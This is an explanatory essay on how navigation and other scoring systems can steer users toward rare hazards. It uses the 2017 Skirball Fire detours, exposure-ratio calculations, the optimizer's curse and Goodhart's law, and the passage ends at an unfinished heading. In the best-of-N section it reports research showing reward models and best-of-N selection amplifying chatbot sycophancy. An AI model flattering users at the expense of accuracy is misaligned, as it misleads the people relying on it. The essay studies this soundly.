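# When optimizing for a proxy steers users toward rare catastrophic states

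## The 2017 wildfire detours and the terms needed to describe them

Many software systems choose things for people, such as a route to work, the next post in a feed, or the wording of a reply. They score the options on something measurable, like travel time or clicks, and offer the one that scores best. The score is a stand-in for what people want, and the two usually agree closely enough that nobody notices the difference. Occasionally, though, a danger makes an option score better, and the system then sends people toward the danger more often than they would have gone by themselves. In a widely reported case from December 2017, Los Angeles drivers complained that navigation apps were guiding them into neighborhoods under evacuation because of a wildfire.

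### From the closure to the detour

The Los Angeles Fire Department reported in its *Skirball Fire Update* (2017) that it began responding at 4:52 a.m. on Wednesday, December 6, to a brush fire near the 405 freeway and Mulholland Drive. The 405 carries up to 400,000 vehicles a day, according to The New York Times' *Los Angeles Traffic Woes* (2017), and connects the San Fernando Valley with jobs on the city's west side. The fire closed the freeway in both directions at the height of the morning commute.

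Gridlock followed because there are few alternative routes to the pass that the 405 runs through. James Moore, a civil engineering professor, called the closure "sort of a worst-case scenario" in KPCC's local public radio story *How can we keep traffic flowing during emergencies like wildfires?* (2017). The Los Angeles Times' *Bel-Air brush fire* (2017) reported that morning that the 101, another key route out of the Valley, was open but jammed. Cars spilled onto narrow canyon streets.

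Meanwhile, the city was evacuating the neighborhood beside the closed freeway. NBC Los Angeles' *Hillside Brush Fire Prompts Evacuations Near Getty Center* (2017) lists a mandatory evacuation zone from Mulholland Drive south to Sunset Boulevard and from the 405 east to Roscomare Road. Drivers would look for detours in roughly this area. So the fire created a huge demand for detours while taking residents' cars off some of the streets a detour could use.

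What happened next depends on how an app scores an empty street. Waze, the Google-owned app that drew most of the complaints, gets its speeds from the phones of people who drive with it open. According to *Where do speed estimates come from?*, a page on Wazeopedia, the Waze community's wiki, Waze blends live readings, usually averaged over five minutes, with averages from past weeks for the same time and type of day. Where it has neither, it uses the speed limit. Google's *Data foundation* similarly explains that Google's own traffic data relies more on past data for roads with few live signals. Both descriptions are more recent than the fire. *Routing server*, a volunteer-written description of how Waze chooses routes, also acknowledges that Waze does not disclose its algorithm and that some of the description is speculation.

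If those descriptions are about right, an evacuated street did not have to look unusually fast to be recommended. A few cars moving freely along it would have produced good live readings. Without any cars, there would have been no readings, and the estimate would have moved back toward the street's usual speed on a Wednesday. Either estimate could be enough when every other route is at a standstill. Detouring traffic fills an inhabited canyon road and lowers its score, while a road behind a police cordon stays empty and keeps its score. A speed estimate cannot show whether a street is empty because it is quiet or because everyone has fled.

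The clearest example of a detour is in a USA Today story that KARE 11 (2017) carried. A reporter heading for the Getty Center museum that morning asked Waze for a way around the closed 405. The app suggested backstreets, with a turn onto Bellagio Road and into the heart of Bel Air, without indicating that there was a fire. A police officer at the intersection was stopping drivers from going any further.

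The claim that the apps sent drivers toward the fire because the roads there were empty is less certain than most retellings suggest. Mashable's *LAPD says navigation apps steered people to neighborhoods on fire* (2017) stated as fact that the apps look for roads with few cars and try to route people there. KPCC's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017) said only that the algorithm may have favored empty roads near the flames, since nobody had sent the apps the evacuation boundaries. The Los Angeles Times reported that morning that some of Bel-Air's open canyon roads were jammed with fleeing residents and fire trucks, so the streets can't have been empty across the whole area all morning. They probably cleared at different times, and the mechanism applies to those that had already cleared.

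### What the record holds

Most of the coverage goes back to a police warning, which the police softened within a day. On Wednesday night the Los Angeles Times reported that the Los Angeles Police Department had asked drivers to avoid navigation apps. By Thursday, according to CBS News' *Navigation apps could pose risk in California wildfires* (2017), police spokesman Mike Lopez was saying that people could use the apps near the fires with caution. According to Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017), the police weren't pointing to a systematic issue with the apps, but the article cites no measurement to support that view.

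Slate also reported that officials at roadblocks had turned back cars that apps had sent there. In Jalopnik's *LA Police Ask Drivers To Avoid Using Navigation Apps*, another police spokeswoman, Rosario Herrera, said that the department knew of no specific incident in which an app had led a driver to a fire, and that the warning was preventative. Both accounts can be true if "led to a fire" means reaching the flames, which would exclude drivers whom apps sent the wrong way but officials stopped at a roadblock.

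Drivers posted two different kinds of complaint. One man wrote that Waze had offered to save him eight minutes by taking him through a wildfire. Another user wrote that Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps all still treated the 405 as open. The second complaint is about an out-of-date map and can be explained without any theory about empty streets.

In a December 8 motion, city councilman Paul Koretz (2017) wrote that the apps had recommended streets inside evacuation areas "because the data indicated there was no traffic", and asked two city departments to report on efforts to coordinate with the developers. In remarks that MyNewsLA published, Koretz added that the detours had clogged streets that officials were trying to clear for residents and fire equipment. The motion contains no data of its own. It was still pending in committee the following summer, when the Bel Air-Beverly Crest Neighborhood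 Council (2018) asked the city to take it up again. Los Angeles City Council District 2's *Krekorian Sponsors Mobile Apps Ordinance To Ease Traffic* (2019) later repeated as fact the claim that Waze had sent vehicles into vacated areas.

No count of diverted drivers appears in the police statements, the motion or the press coverage, and the app companies published no routing logs with their replies. The apps may have sent anywhere from a dozen to several thousand cars toward the evacuation zone.

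Nobody attributed an injury to the detours either. The fire department's final bulletin, from December 15, lists three minor injuries, all to firefighters, and no deaths. *Waze Navigates Motorists into Wildfires*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, describes the app as leading drivers into the fire "as they tried to evacuate the area", which goes further than the evidence. The only driver whose trip is recorded in any detail was trying to get past the closure, and met a police officer first.

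### Waze's response

Waze responded by marking road segments as closed on its map. It had marked 110 by Thursday morning, and Jalopnik reported that the city's transportation department had identified only 13 of them. Waze spokeswoman Chelsea Russo gave a figure of about 150 on Thursday in a story that Carrier Management ran, and the total was 443 by Friday afternoon, according to Inverse's *California Fires* (2017). Waze's own posts present the 110 closures as covering Southern California, where several fires were burning, and none of the figures measures how many cars were diverted. The 405 had also reopened by 1 p.m. on Wednesday, before any of the three counts.

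Russo said that on any other day the app would have shown such neighborhoods as off limits within an hour or two, but the fires were moving too fast to keep up with. The company told Inverse that the process had worked "as efficiently as it could". Part of the delay occurred outside the company. City officials told KPCC that a closure report went through several verification checks, starting with officers in the field, before it reached Waze. The transportation department did not work with Google Maps, which got some alerts from Waze.

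Waze later added a feature that routes drivers around active evacuation zones. If an authority has supplied the boundaries in advance, the default route avoids the zone even when that takes longer. If officials draw up the zone during the crisis, the app may still route people through it until the map is updated, according to Waze's help page. The pilot of the advance zones covered New York City, Virginia Beach and three southeastern states, but not California. A separate alert, described in Waze's *Request for Evacuation Zones & Crisis Alerts Activation Notification*, appears only when the driver's destination is inside the zone. The Getty Center is across the 405 from the 2017 evacuation zone, so the reporter driving there would not have seen the alert.

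Waze's *Building Resilient Communities*, which describes the company's work during the later Greater Los Angeles wildfires, reports about 5,000 segments with closure information, affecting 177,500 drives. This suggests that Waze can work out how many trips a closure affects, and so could have published something more informative about 2017. The 177,500 figure does not measure how many people were sent toward danger.

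### Proxy, objective and baseline

A *proxy* is the measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what people want. Waze promises drivers the "most optimal route", which the *Routing server* description defines by default as the list of roads with the smallest total travel time. According to the same description, drivers' manual reports of jams and accidents appear on the map for information only and do not affect the route.

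The *true objective* is what the users or designers want, including safety, whether or not anyone measures it. For a commuter on December 6, that meant getting to work quickly without driving into a fire and, presumably, without blocking families who were evacuating. On most mornings the fastest route meets all of these goals reasonably well, so it is hard to notice that choosing routes by speed leaves some of them out.

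The *training distribution* is the set of situations a system learned from or was tested on, along with how often each occurred. For Waze's speed estimates, this is largely the past weeks of driving on each street. Those weeks contain many ordinary Wednesday mornings but almost certainly none with the freeway shut and half of Bel-Air under evacuation orders.

To call the detours a failure of the app, we also need to compare them with a *baseline policy*, which is what drivers would have chosen on their own or what an earlier version of the system would have recommended. A driver without an app might have sat on the 101, gone home, or tried the Bel-Air backstreets from memory and met the same police officer. Melissa Menard, who lives on a canyon road near the 405, told KPCC that her street was so clogged while she prepared for a possible evacuation that she felt trapped. Some of those cars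 were surely following an app, but we can't tell from her account how many would have been there anyway.

*Optimization strength* is how hard a system searches for high proxy scores, for example how many options it compares before choosing the best. A commuter might compare the three routes to work they know, while Waze also considers side streets. KPCC described Waze as giving short trips a very high priority and main roads a lower one. A wider search is more likely to find a street that scores well for a bad reason. Paul Krekorian, another councilman, had already tried and failed to get Waze to drop some of the area's smaller streets from its routing. He was concerned about traffic, but the change would also have reduced optimization strength by leaving Waze fewer routes to compare.

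### Unseen states and unrecorded harm

An *unseen state* is a situation missing, or nearly missing, from the training distribution. The evacuated streets of December 6 are a good candidate. *Unrecorded harm* is harm that doesn't show up in the data, even though the system has data on the situation where it occurs. The same canyon roads provide an example. Residents near the pass had complained for years that Waze filled their narrow streets with traffic and, as KPCC put it, hampered emergency response "even on a good day". Waze had plenty of data on how fast cars were moving on those streets on those days, but an ambulance stuck behind them would have appeared, at most, as one more slow vehicle.

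The two problems call for different remedies. An unseen state differs from past data in some way, so a monitor might notice it, whereas unrecorded harm looks like ordinary data. More data may also help less than one would hope. Suppose Waze's history included fifty earlier evacuations but recorded only traffic speeds. The evacuated streets would appear as clear roads or gaps in the data. An evacuation would no longer be an unseen state, but its danger would be an unrecorded harm, and the app would keep recommending those streets.

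This is also why it's hard to assign the case a single cause. The AI Incident Database classifies it as "Robustness", meaning that the system operated unsafely because of its environment or a change in it, rather than "Specification", meaning that its behavior didn't match the designer's true intentions. The fire did change the environment, but travel time had always left out the danger of fire, and this omission mattered only once there was a fire.

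Cases also differ in whether the hazard affects an option's score. In *random error* it doesn't, and the system sends people into danger about as often as the baseline policy would. The apps that still showed the 405 as open seem to be an example, since commuters without an app would have headed for the 405 too. In *active steering* the hazard improves the option's score, so people meet it more often than they would under the baseline, and searching harder for good scores tends to make things worse. The detour onto Bellagio Road looks like active steering, if the street was competitive only because its residents had left.

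Distinguishing steering from random error requires the *exposure ratio*, which is the probability of meeting the hazard under the system's recommendations divided by the probability of meeting it under the baseline policy. Both probabilities are unknown for the Skirball Fire. Angry posts can't be used to estimate them, because so many people use these apps that a few would have ended up at a roadblock and complained even if the fire had not improved any street's score.

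## Calculating whether a score draws users toward a hazard

Nobody outside the app companies can calculate an exposure ratio for the Skirball Fire, because the routing logs were never made public. A company that keeps such logs can calculate the ratio for its own system, and so can an auditor with access to them. The calculation has four steps.

1. Name the hazard in terms that a record can confirm afterwards. "A street under an evacuation order when the driver would have reached it" will do. "A dangerous street" won't, because two people could disagree about which streets count.
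2. Estimate how the hazard changes the proxy score, by comparing options that have the hazard with options that don't. What matters most is how often each kind gets a winning score, which the averages may not reveal.
3. Compute the exposure ratio, using the same set of trips for the system and the baseline. Above 1, the system draws people toward the hazard. Below 1, it keeps them away.
4. Repeat the calculation with the system comparing fewer options, and then more. A ratio that climbs with the number of options is the mark of active steering, while random error leaves it near 1.

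The hazard label usually has to come from outside the data used to compute the score. Speed readings, for example, contain no evacuation boundaries, so the analyst has to add them from the fire department's records. Rare hazards also require a lot of data. If 1 baseline trip in 10,000 meets the hazard, 100,000 trips will yield about ten cases, which is too few for a precise ratio. Replaying old trips also leaves out the traffic that the new recommendations would have created.

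### An invented detour

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a detour looks empty at rush hour with probability 0.02 normally and 0.9 if it has been evacuated. Averaged over the year, 1 detour in 10,000 is under evacuation. Out of a million detours, 100 are evacuated and 90 of those look empty, as do about 20,000 of the others. So the chance that an empty-looking detour is evacuated is 90 in roughly 20,090, or about 0.45%.

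That is 45 times the base rate, so the exposure ratio is 45 if the app recommends only detours that look empty and drivers on their own would pick a detour at random. More than 99% of the recommendations still lead to a street that is merely quiet, so a company could run this app for years without noticing anything wrong.

On a fire day, 5% of detours might be under evacuation. Out of 1,000 detours, 50 are then evacuated, and 45 of those look empty, as do 19 of the other 950. The probability that an empty-looking detour is under evacuation is therefore 45 in 64, or about 70%. This is higher than the day before because more detours are under evacuation, even though the app works exactly as it did.

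Although the danger on the fire day is far greater than on an average day, the exposure ratio is only 14, because it can never exceed 1 divided by the base rate. When 5% of detours are evacuated, that limit is 20. Anyone who reports the ratio should therefore include the plain probability, and should calculate both separately for the bad days.

The 70% may be too low. When a closed freeway pushes its traffic onto all the other streets, fewer safe detours will look empty. If the probability that a safe detour looks empty falls from 0.02 to 0.005, the 70% rises to about 90%.

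### Searching harder

Suppose next that evacuated roads always look fastest, and that each road has an independent 5% chance of being evacuated. Choosing a road at random gives 5% exposure. An app that picks the fastest-looking of 10 roads will choose an evacuated one unless all 10 are open, so its exposure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 roads, exposure is about 92%. The exposure ratio rises from 1 for a random choice to about 8 with 10 roads and more than 18 with 50.

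The number of candidates limits how much the score can increase exposure. The app can recommend an evacuated road only if at least one of its *n* candidates is evacuated, and the chance of that is at most *n* times the base rate. So an app that compares three randomly drawn routes can at most triple the exposure, whatever score it uses. This bound is useful when nobody knows yet how the hazard affects the score.

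This result depends on the words "always" and "independently". With the earlier probabilities (0.9 and 0.02), if the app picks at random among the roads that look empty, some safe roads tie with the evacuated ones. Exposure still rises as the app compares more roads, but it levels off at about 70%. The roads are also not independent, because evacuation orders cover blocks of neighboring streets. If all 10 candidates run through the same neighborhood, they are all evacuated or all open, and comparing them leaves exposure at 5%. A wider search would then raise exposure by reaching into an evacuation zone that a narrower search would have missed.

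Wahi (2026) argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that, in language models generally, a scoring error that is rare in the baseline can become common once a system selects for high scores. An error of the same size on every option does not have this effect. For example, an app that underestimates every route by five minutes misleads its users about travel time but still ranks the routes correctly.

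### When the hazard lowers the score

Many hazards slow traffic, and in those cases optimizing harder for speed makes people safer. A flooded street or a crash scene usually has a queue in front of it, so an app that avoids queues will keep drivers away from both. In the invented example, if evacuated roads always looked slowest, an app choosing the fastest-looking of two roads would pick an evacuated one on only 0.25% of trips, and an app choosing from 10 would almost never pick one.

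It isn't always clear whether a score draws users toward a hazard or away from it. *A Review of Data Analytic Applications in Road Traffic Safety. Part 2* uses four predictive models to rank the four shortest paths through a simulated network of 14 junctions by crash risk. Predicted risk rose with path length in three of the models but fell in the fourth, a neural network.

The two directions can occur within one system. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. For each of many questions that contained a user's mistake, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They scored the replies with reward models, programs trained to predict what people will prefer. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions,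 the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then had a model write N replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the rest, so an audit that pooled all the questions could have found little change.

Shapira and colleagues also proved an exact formula for the change in exposure:

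exposure with best-of-N − baseline exposure = N × Cov(g, Uᴺ⁻¹)

Here g is 1 for an option with the hazard and 0 otherwise, and U is the share of baseline options that score no higher than this one. The covariance is positive when hazardous options are concentrated near the top of the ranking. For the roads that always look fastest, the formula gives an increase of 35 percentage points at N = 10, from 5% to 40%. An analyst with a large labelled sample of baseline options can use the formula to estimate exposure for any N without running the system at that N.

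The direction can also change as the number of candidates, N, grows. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) analyzed whether a language model's correct or incorrect answers get the top score. The top score tends to come from the group with the better average when there are few candidates, and from the group with more extremely high scores when there are many. Suppose the scores of good and bad options both follow bell curves, and the bad options score worse on average but vary more. Then the best bad option catches up with the best good one at roughly N = exp(d² / 2s²), where d is the gap between the averages and s is the gap between the standard deviations. With s = 1, this gives about 7 candidates for d = 2 and about 90 for d = 3. The formula ignores how rare the bad options are, so a rare hazard will catch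 up later than this. In other formal results, reviewed in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome also depends on the tail of the proxy's error.

The table applies this to the 5% fire day. In its third row, evacuated roads score one point worse on average than open roads, but their scores have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. This might happen if the app had no live readings from the evacuated roads and had to guess.

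| How evacuated roads score (invented) | 1 option | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fastest | 5% | 10% | 40% | 92% |
| Usually look empty, when few others do | 5% | 9% | 34% | 68% |
| Worse on average, but more variable | 5% | 3% | 6% | 13% |
| Always slowest | 5% | 0.25% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The score in the third row looks protective with two options but more than doubles the exposure with 50. A test has to use as many options as the system will compare in service, or its result may be wrong about whether the score moves users toward the hazard or away from it.

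### Why average travel time barely registers the problem

Navigation software generally optimizes for travel time, as Skaug and Nojoumian (2026) note, so a developer would naturally judge a new version by the average minutes it saves. In the invented example's year-round figures, 0.45% of drivers on empty-looking detours arrive at an evacuated street. If each of them loses an hour, the average loss among all drivers who take such detours is 16 seconds. If one trip in 20 involves such a detour, the average over all trips changes by less than a second, which no one would notice amid the normal variation in traffic.

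That assumes the drivers lose time. A driver who crosses the evacuation zone without meeting a roadblock arrives early and improves the average. The average would not include the harm from smoke, fear or a delayed fire engine.

On real roads too, faster routes can carry a higher risk of ordinary crashes. ABC13's *New Texas A&M research could lead to safer routes on navigation apps* (2022) describes a study of more than 29,000 road segments, in which routes that cut travel time by 8% raised the risk of a crash by 23%. Texas A&M Engineering's *Navigation tools could steer drivers to shortest but not safest route* (2022) gives the same 8% for the drive between Dallas-Fort Worth and Bryan-College Station, but reports that the probability of a crash increases "to 20%". It presumably means by 20%, since a 20% chance of crashing on a single drive is implausibly high. UBC Engineering's *New algorithm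 maps safest routes for city drivers* reports that in another road network, the safest route was 22% safer than the fastest, which was only 11% faster.

These figures compare the fastest route with the safest. They are not exposure ratios, because many drivers would have taken the fastest route even without an app. But a developer who looked only at travel time would count the fastest route as an improvement in every case.

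### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a problem with picking the highest score that arises even without a hazard. When someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high, even if each estimate is right on average. This happens because an option is more likely to be picked when its value is overestimated.

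Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof of the curse. The winner, meaning the option with the highest estimate, has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's and a true value no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error on the truly best option. That error averages zero, so the winner's overestimate averages zero or more.

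With three equally good options and normally distributed errors, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates. With 10 options it is 1.54. The effect shrinks when the options really differ, but less than Smith and Winkler first reported. In 2007 they corrected their figure for three options spaced one standard deviation apart from 0.22 to 0.54. The best of those three options still has the highest estimate 73% of the time. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post with the same title as the original paper, emphasizes that the curse is the inflated estimate and that the decision itself may be fine.

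For a driver, the curse means that a route predicted to take 30 minutes takes 33. If the app's errors are unrelated to evacuations, comparing more routes will make the chosen route exceed its predicted time by more, but the exposure ratio will stay at 1. The app can steer drivers toward a fire only if its errors are correlated with the hazard.

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) explains that when options carry different biases, taking the maximum selects for bias as well as noise. Its example is an auction, where the winner may be the bidder with the most hubris. Similarly, an evacuated street's score is too good for a reason that won't average out. More competition makes the problem worse in auctions too. According to a review that *Decision System Engineering* cites, groups of three or four bidders made some profit, while groups of six or seven lost money.

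A hazard can also get the highest score just because its value is harder to estimate. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on AI alignment, gives an example with five actions worth 10 dollars each, whose estimates are typically off by 2 dollars, and five that would lose 20 dollars each, whose estimates are typically off by 100. The action with the highest estimate will probably be one of the five bad ones.

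Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, giving less weight to less reliable estimates. Researchers are still studying how best to correct a winner's estimate, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best method depends on the decision-maker's objective. For the detour, the prior would have to include the chance that an empty street is under evacuation, so somebody would have to think of evacuations beforehand. *Goodhart's Curse* adds that a wide enough search will tend to find any flaws in the prior.

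### Which form of Goodhart's law fits the wildfire case

People usually summarize Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens.

- In the *regressional* form, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, and selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. The optimizer's curse works in the same way. No inexact measure escapes it.
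- In the *extremal* form, selection leads into conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The developers may have fitted too simple a model to ordinary conditions, or the relationship may really be different in the new ones, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.
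- In the *causal* form, the optimizer's own action changes the relationship. Someone who builds many windmills where the wind is strongest may slow the wind.

They also describe an adversarial form, which involves another party with different goals and isn't needed to explain a wildfire detour.

If the empty-street account of the Skirball Fire is right, the detours fit the extremal form, specifically a change in regime. An empty street is ordinarily a quick and harmless way to work. When a street is empty because it has been evacuated, the app's estimate of speed may still be accurate, but a fast route is no longer likely to be safe, and selecting for speed leads the app to those streets. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional form to interpolation and the extremal form to extrapolation, and describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

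The word "extremal" is a little misleading here, because an evacuated street could get the best score at its usual speed while the other routes were jammed. An alarm for abnormally high speeds might therefore never have gone off.

The wildfire case does not fit Manheim and Garrabrant's causal form, which they reserve for interventions, because the app did not empty the streets. They argue that merely selecting options under a mistaken idea of what causes a good score leads to regressional or extremal effects. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term more broadly, and counts it as causal when a system selects long answers because length and quality share a cause. The wildfire case might qualify by that reading, since the fire both emptied the streets and made them dangerous.

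The narrower definition is more useful to someone looking for a fix because it separates two problems that detours can cause during a fire. An app might send cars into an evacuated street because it doesn't account for why the street is empty, and up-to-date evacuation boundaries would prevent that. An app might also send so many cars down an inhabited canyon road that residents can't get out. In that case, the app has changed the road by recommending it, like the builder who slows the wind. Evacuation boundaries won't help if the road lies just outside them, so the app would have to account for the traffic it creates.

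## Sorting routing and delivery incidents by cause

Someone investigating a single accident rarely has the routing logs needed to calculate an exposure ratio. A simpler test is to ask how the route would have scored without the hazard, with everything else unchanged. If the score would have been worse, the hazard made the route more likely to be chosen, and the case is active steering. This happens when a street looks fast because it has been evacuated. If the score would have been the same, the system was missing a fact about the road. For example, a truck's route under a low bridge looks as fast as it would if the bridge were a meter higher.

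In other accidents the route was fine and the driver misunderstood an instruction. *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) describes a driver who reached a freeway on-ramp beside a railroad track at night. His navigation device told him to turn right, and he turned onto the track. Ten kilometers later a train destroyed the car, although he jumped out in time. The instruction was ambiguous, but no change to the route's score would have prevented the accident.

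The exposure ratio alone can't show whether incidents result from steering or from information the app lacks. Truck drivers who plan their own trips may keep to roads they know have enough clearance. An app that ignores bridge heights would send them under low bridges more often than they would go on their own, so the ratio would exceed 1 even though low bridges never improved a route's score. Recalculating the ratio with more candidate routes distinguishes the two causes, because the ratio rises only if there is steering.

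### The "Death by GPS" study

Lin and colleagues asked several police departments and national agencies, including two American federal safety agencies, for records of serious accidents involving navigation devices, and found that nobody kept any. So they borrowed a method from public health, where researchers study rare events such as homicide-suicides by collecting news stories about them.

The researchers searched LexisNexis, a news database, for English-language stories from 2010 onward and refined their keywords until about 41% of the results were relevant. This gave them 408 articles. Two researchers read them all and removed opinion columns and repeat accounts of the same event, which left 158 incidents. Two coders with degrees in both geography and computer science then agreed on a set of categories and tested it by coding the same 40 articles. Their Cohen's kappa for the technological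 cause of the incident was 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They then split the remaining articles.

The 158 incidents include 52 deaths. Twenty-three incidents caused serious injuries but no deaths, and more than half caused neither. In one of the milder cases, skiers bound for the Alpine resort of La Plagne arrived in Plagne, a town 715 km away. Ninety of the incidents were crashes, and 31 left people stuck, typically on a dirt road and often in bad weather.

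Of the crashes in the news stories, 57% involved only one vehicle, compared with 15% in a representative sample of American crashes. Collisions with buildings, walls, guardrails and overhead bridges made up 42% of the crashes in the news stories and less than 2% of the national sample. Navigation probably explains some of this difference. News selection probably does too, since journalists are more likely to report a truck wedged under a bridge than a rear-end collision.

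The coders had enough information to name a technological cause for 120 of the 158 incidents. In 64 of these (53%), a road attribute such as surface, width or height limit was missing or incorrect. Only 3 (3%) involved a temporary blockage, the category closest to an evacuated street. The table regroups the causes, and its last column shows the result of imagining the hazard gone.

| Technological cause | Incidents | Did the hazard raise the score? |
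|---|---|---|
| Road surface, width or other physical feature missing | 30 | Possibly |
| Height limit missing | 17 | Unlikely |
| Temporary blockage missing | 3 | Possibly |
| Other attribute missing (traffic rules, borders, private land, ferries, bridge limits) | 14 | Unlikely |
| Road itself missing or wrong | 5 | Unlikely |
| Wrong destination | 15 | Unlikely |
| Unclear or misread instructions | 18 | Unlikely |
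| Unsuitable or unexplained route preference | 18 | Possibly |

So steering is unlikely in 69 of the 120 incidents, though a few of these are arguable. For instance, if the map records a ferry line as a road, a route along it will score well as a shortcut. But a real road across the same water would score just as well, so the water adds nothing to the score.

The other 51 could belong in either category, because the coders recorded which fact was missing but not whether the hazard made the route look better. An unpaved road may be empty because it is bad, for example, and a score based on live speeds could then favor it for being empty. That can't have happened in at least one of the worst cases, in which a Canadian couple chose their device's "shortest path" option and followed a poorly maintained road into rural Nevada. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. A score based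 only on distance doesn't depend on how many other people use the road.

Most of the recorded accidents are therefore probably not steering in the strict sense, and most of the remedies are mundane. Lin and colleagues suggest that map companies leave a road out of their networks until they know at least its surface and height limit. They also want routing to account for the vehicle and the weather, so that an app would not send a sedan down a dirt road after 20 centimeters of rain. Better routing would not have helped much in the 21 fatal incidents where the driver was distracted, in five of them by an inessential feature of the device such as zooming the map.

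The 3% figure for temporary blockages is a poor guide to how common steering is today. News stories over-represent fatal accidents, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, and they miss deaths where no witness or other evidence revealed the device's role. If police turned a driver back at a roadblock, the news normally wouldn't report it. Steering toward empty streets also requires live traffic data, which many navigation devices lacked around 2010. In addition, 97% of the articles came from five English-speaking countries, and nobody knows how many safe trips there were to compare with the 158 bad ones. The devices have probably saved many lives too, by helping people reach assistance or avoid getting lost.

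### Detours since 2017

On November 19, 2023, a dust storm caused long delays on Interstate 15, the main road from Las Vegas toward Los Angeles. Google Maps offered Shelby Easler and three relatives a detour that was supposedly 50 minutes faster, according to Audacy's *Google Maps takes woman on traumatizing detour through Mojave Desert*. They also thought it would be safer. The detour became a dirt track through the desert, where several cars that had apparently followed the same directions got stuck. In a post that appears in Fox Business' *Multiple cars stranded after Google Maps leads them 'straight into the desert'*, Easler described driving at about 2 miles per hour while the track wrecked the cars.

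This incident was not steering, even though a hazard and a bad recommendation coincided. The dust storm was on the highway, while the danger on the detour was its surface, and a smooth paved road in the same place would have looked at least as fast to the app. The app seems to have overestimated the speed of a dirt track, probably for a long time, but on most days this did no harm because the interstate was faster anyway. The error mattered only once the better route had failed, as in the Skirball Fire. Tests on ordinary days would have been unlikely to reveal it.

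Google apologized and told Fox Business that it would no longer send drivers between Las Vegas and Barstow down those roads, but this fixes only that route. A sheriff in Arizona warned drivers about the app again in the summer of 2026, according to *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts* (Pujol, 2026).

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, runs a monitor of AI incidents that includes two more reports involving dirt roads. Its summaries are AI-generated. *Google Maps Error Strands Tourists in Australian Wilderness for a Week* (2024) describes two German tourists who followed the app onto a closed road and took a week to reach safety. The app presumably lacked data about the closure. *Google Maps glitch strands drivers on Utah's East Mountain* (2024) describes nine incidents in which people searched for "Utah" and ended up on a remote mountain road,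 one of them in an 18-wheel truck. The app presumably needed a single point to represent the whole state. If so, these are destination errors, like that of the skiers in Plagne, and better data about the road might not have prevented them.

Map data can omit a bridge collapse even after people have reported it. Fortune (2023) covered a lawsuit over the death of a driver named Paxson, who drove off the unguarded edge of a collapsed bridge in North Carolina and fell about 20 feet. According to the lawsuit, several people had told Google about the collapse in the preceding years. One resident's emails in the court filing include a November 2020 confirmation that Google had received her report and was reviewing it. The emails are good evidence that somebody told the company, but blame for the death is a separate allegation, and the lawsuit also names several property management companies. Nothing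 in the account suggests that the collapse made the route look faster.

Rio de Janeiro is the hardest case to classify. The OECD's *Fatal GPS Misdirection in Rio's Favelas* collects press reports from February 2025 about navigation apps that led tourists and ride-share passengers into neighborhoods controlled by drug gangs, where several people were shot dead. The entry treats this as a malfunction, but the apps may have worked as designed. The simplest explanation is that they had no data on gang control, since it is not an ordinary property of a road.

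Steering is also possible. If local drivers avoid these streets, the streets will be clear, and an app that looks for fast routes will favor them. To check this, an auditor would need traffic speeds on comparable streets inside and outside gang territory, and would have to test whether the apps choose gang-controlled streets more often when they compare more routes. The apps' exposure ratio also depends on the baseline. It is probably well above 1 relative to a local taxi driver who knows which turns to avoid, but may be close to 1 relative to a tourist with a paper map. Shootings are also an unrecorded harm when the data contain only travel times.

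Hikers have similar problems. *Google Maps said a hike would take 5 hours* (Steacy, 2026) describes hikers who were rescued from the Howe Sound Crest Trail in British Columbia after planning their trip with a Google Maps printout. The printout gave 5 hours and 13 minutes for the 18 km route, but the volunteers who rescued them said 12 to 14 hours was realistic. The printout's estimate assumed a pace of about 3.5 km per hour on a trail with loose rock, scrambling and more than 1,300 meters of climbing. The printout also warned that walking directions might not reflect real conditions.

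The missing fact here was the terrain. The app may not have selected anything if the hikers had already decided on the trail, but people can also use its time estimates to select a trail themselves. Someone with six free hours might look for a hike that fits. Realistic times would rule this one out, but times that depend mostly on distance make a brutal trail look like an easy one of the same length, so the search no longer screens it out.

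*Hikers who used AI to plan trip had to be rescued* (Williams, 2026) reports that three novice hikers needed rescue from Mount Shasta in California in September 2026 after using Google's chatbot Gemini to help plan their trip. This incident can't be classified without knowing what Gemini told the hikers, because novices got into trouble on mountains before chatbots existed, and Gemini might have given a warning that they ignored. None of the accounts of these later incidents includes an official reconstruction of how the software arrived at its answer, so all the classifications are provisional.

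### How a delivery limit can tighten itself

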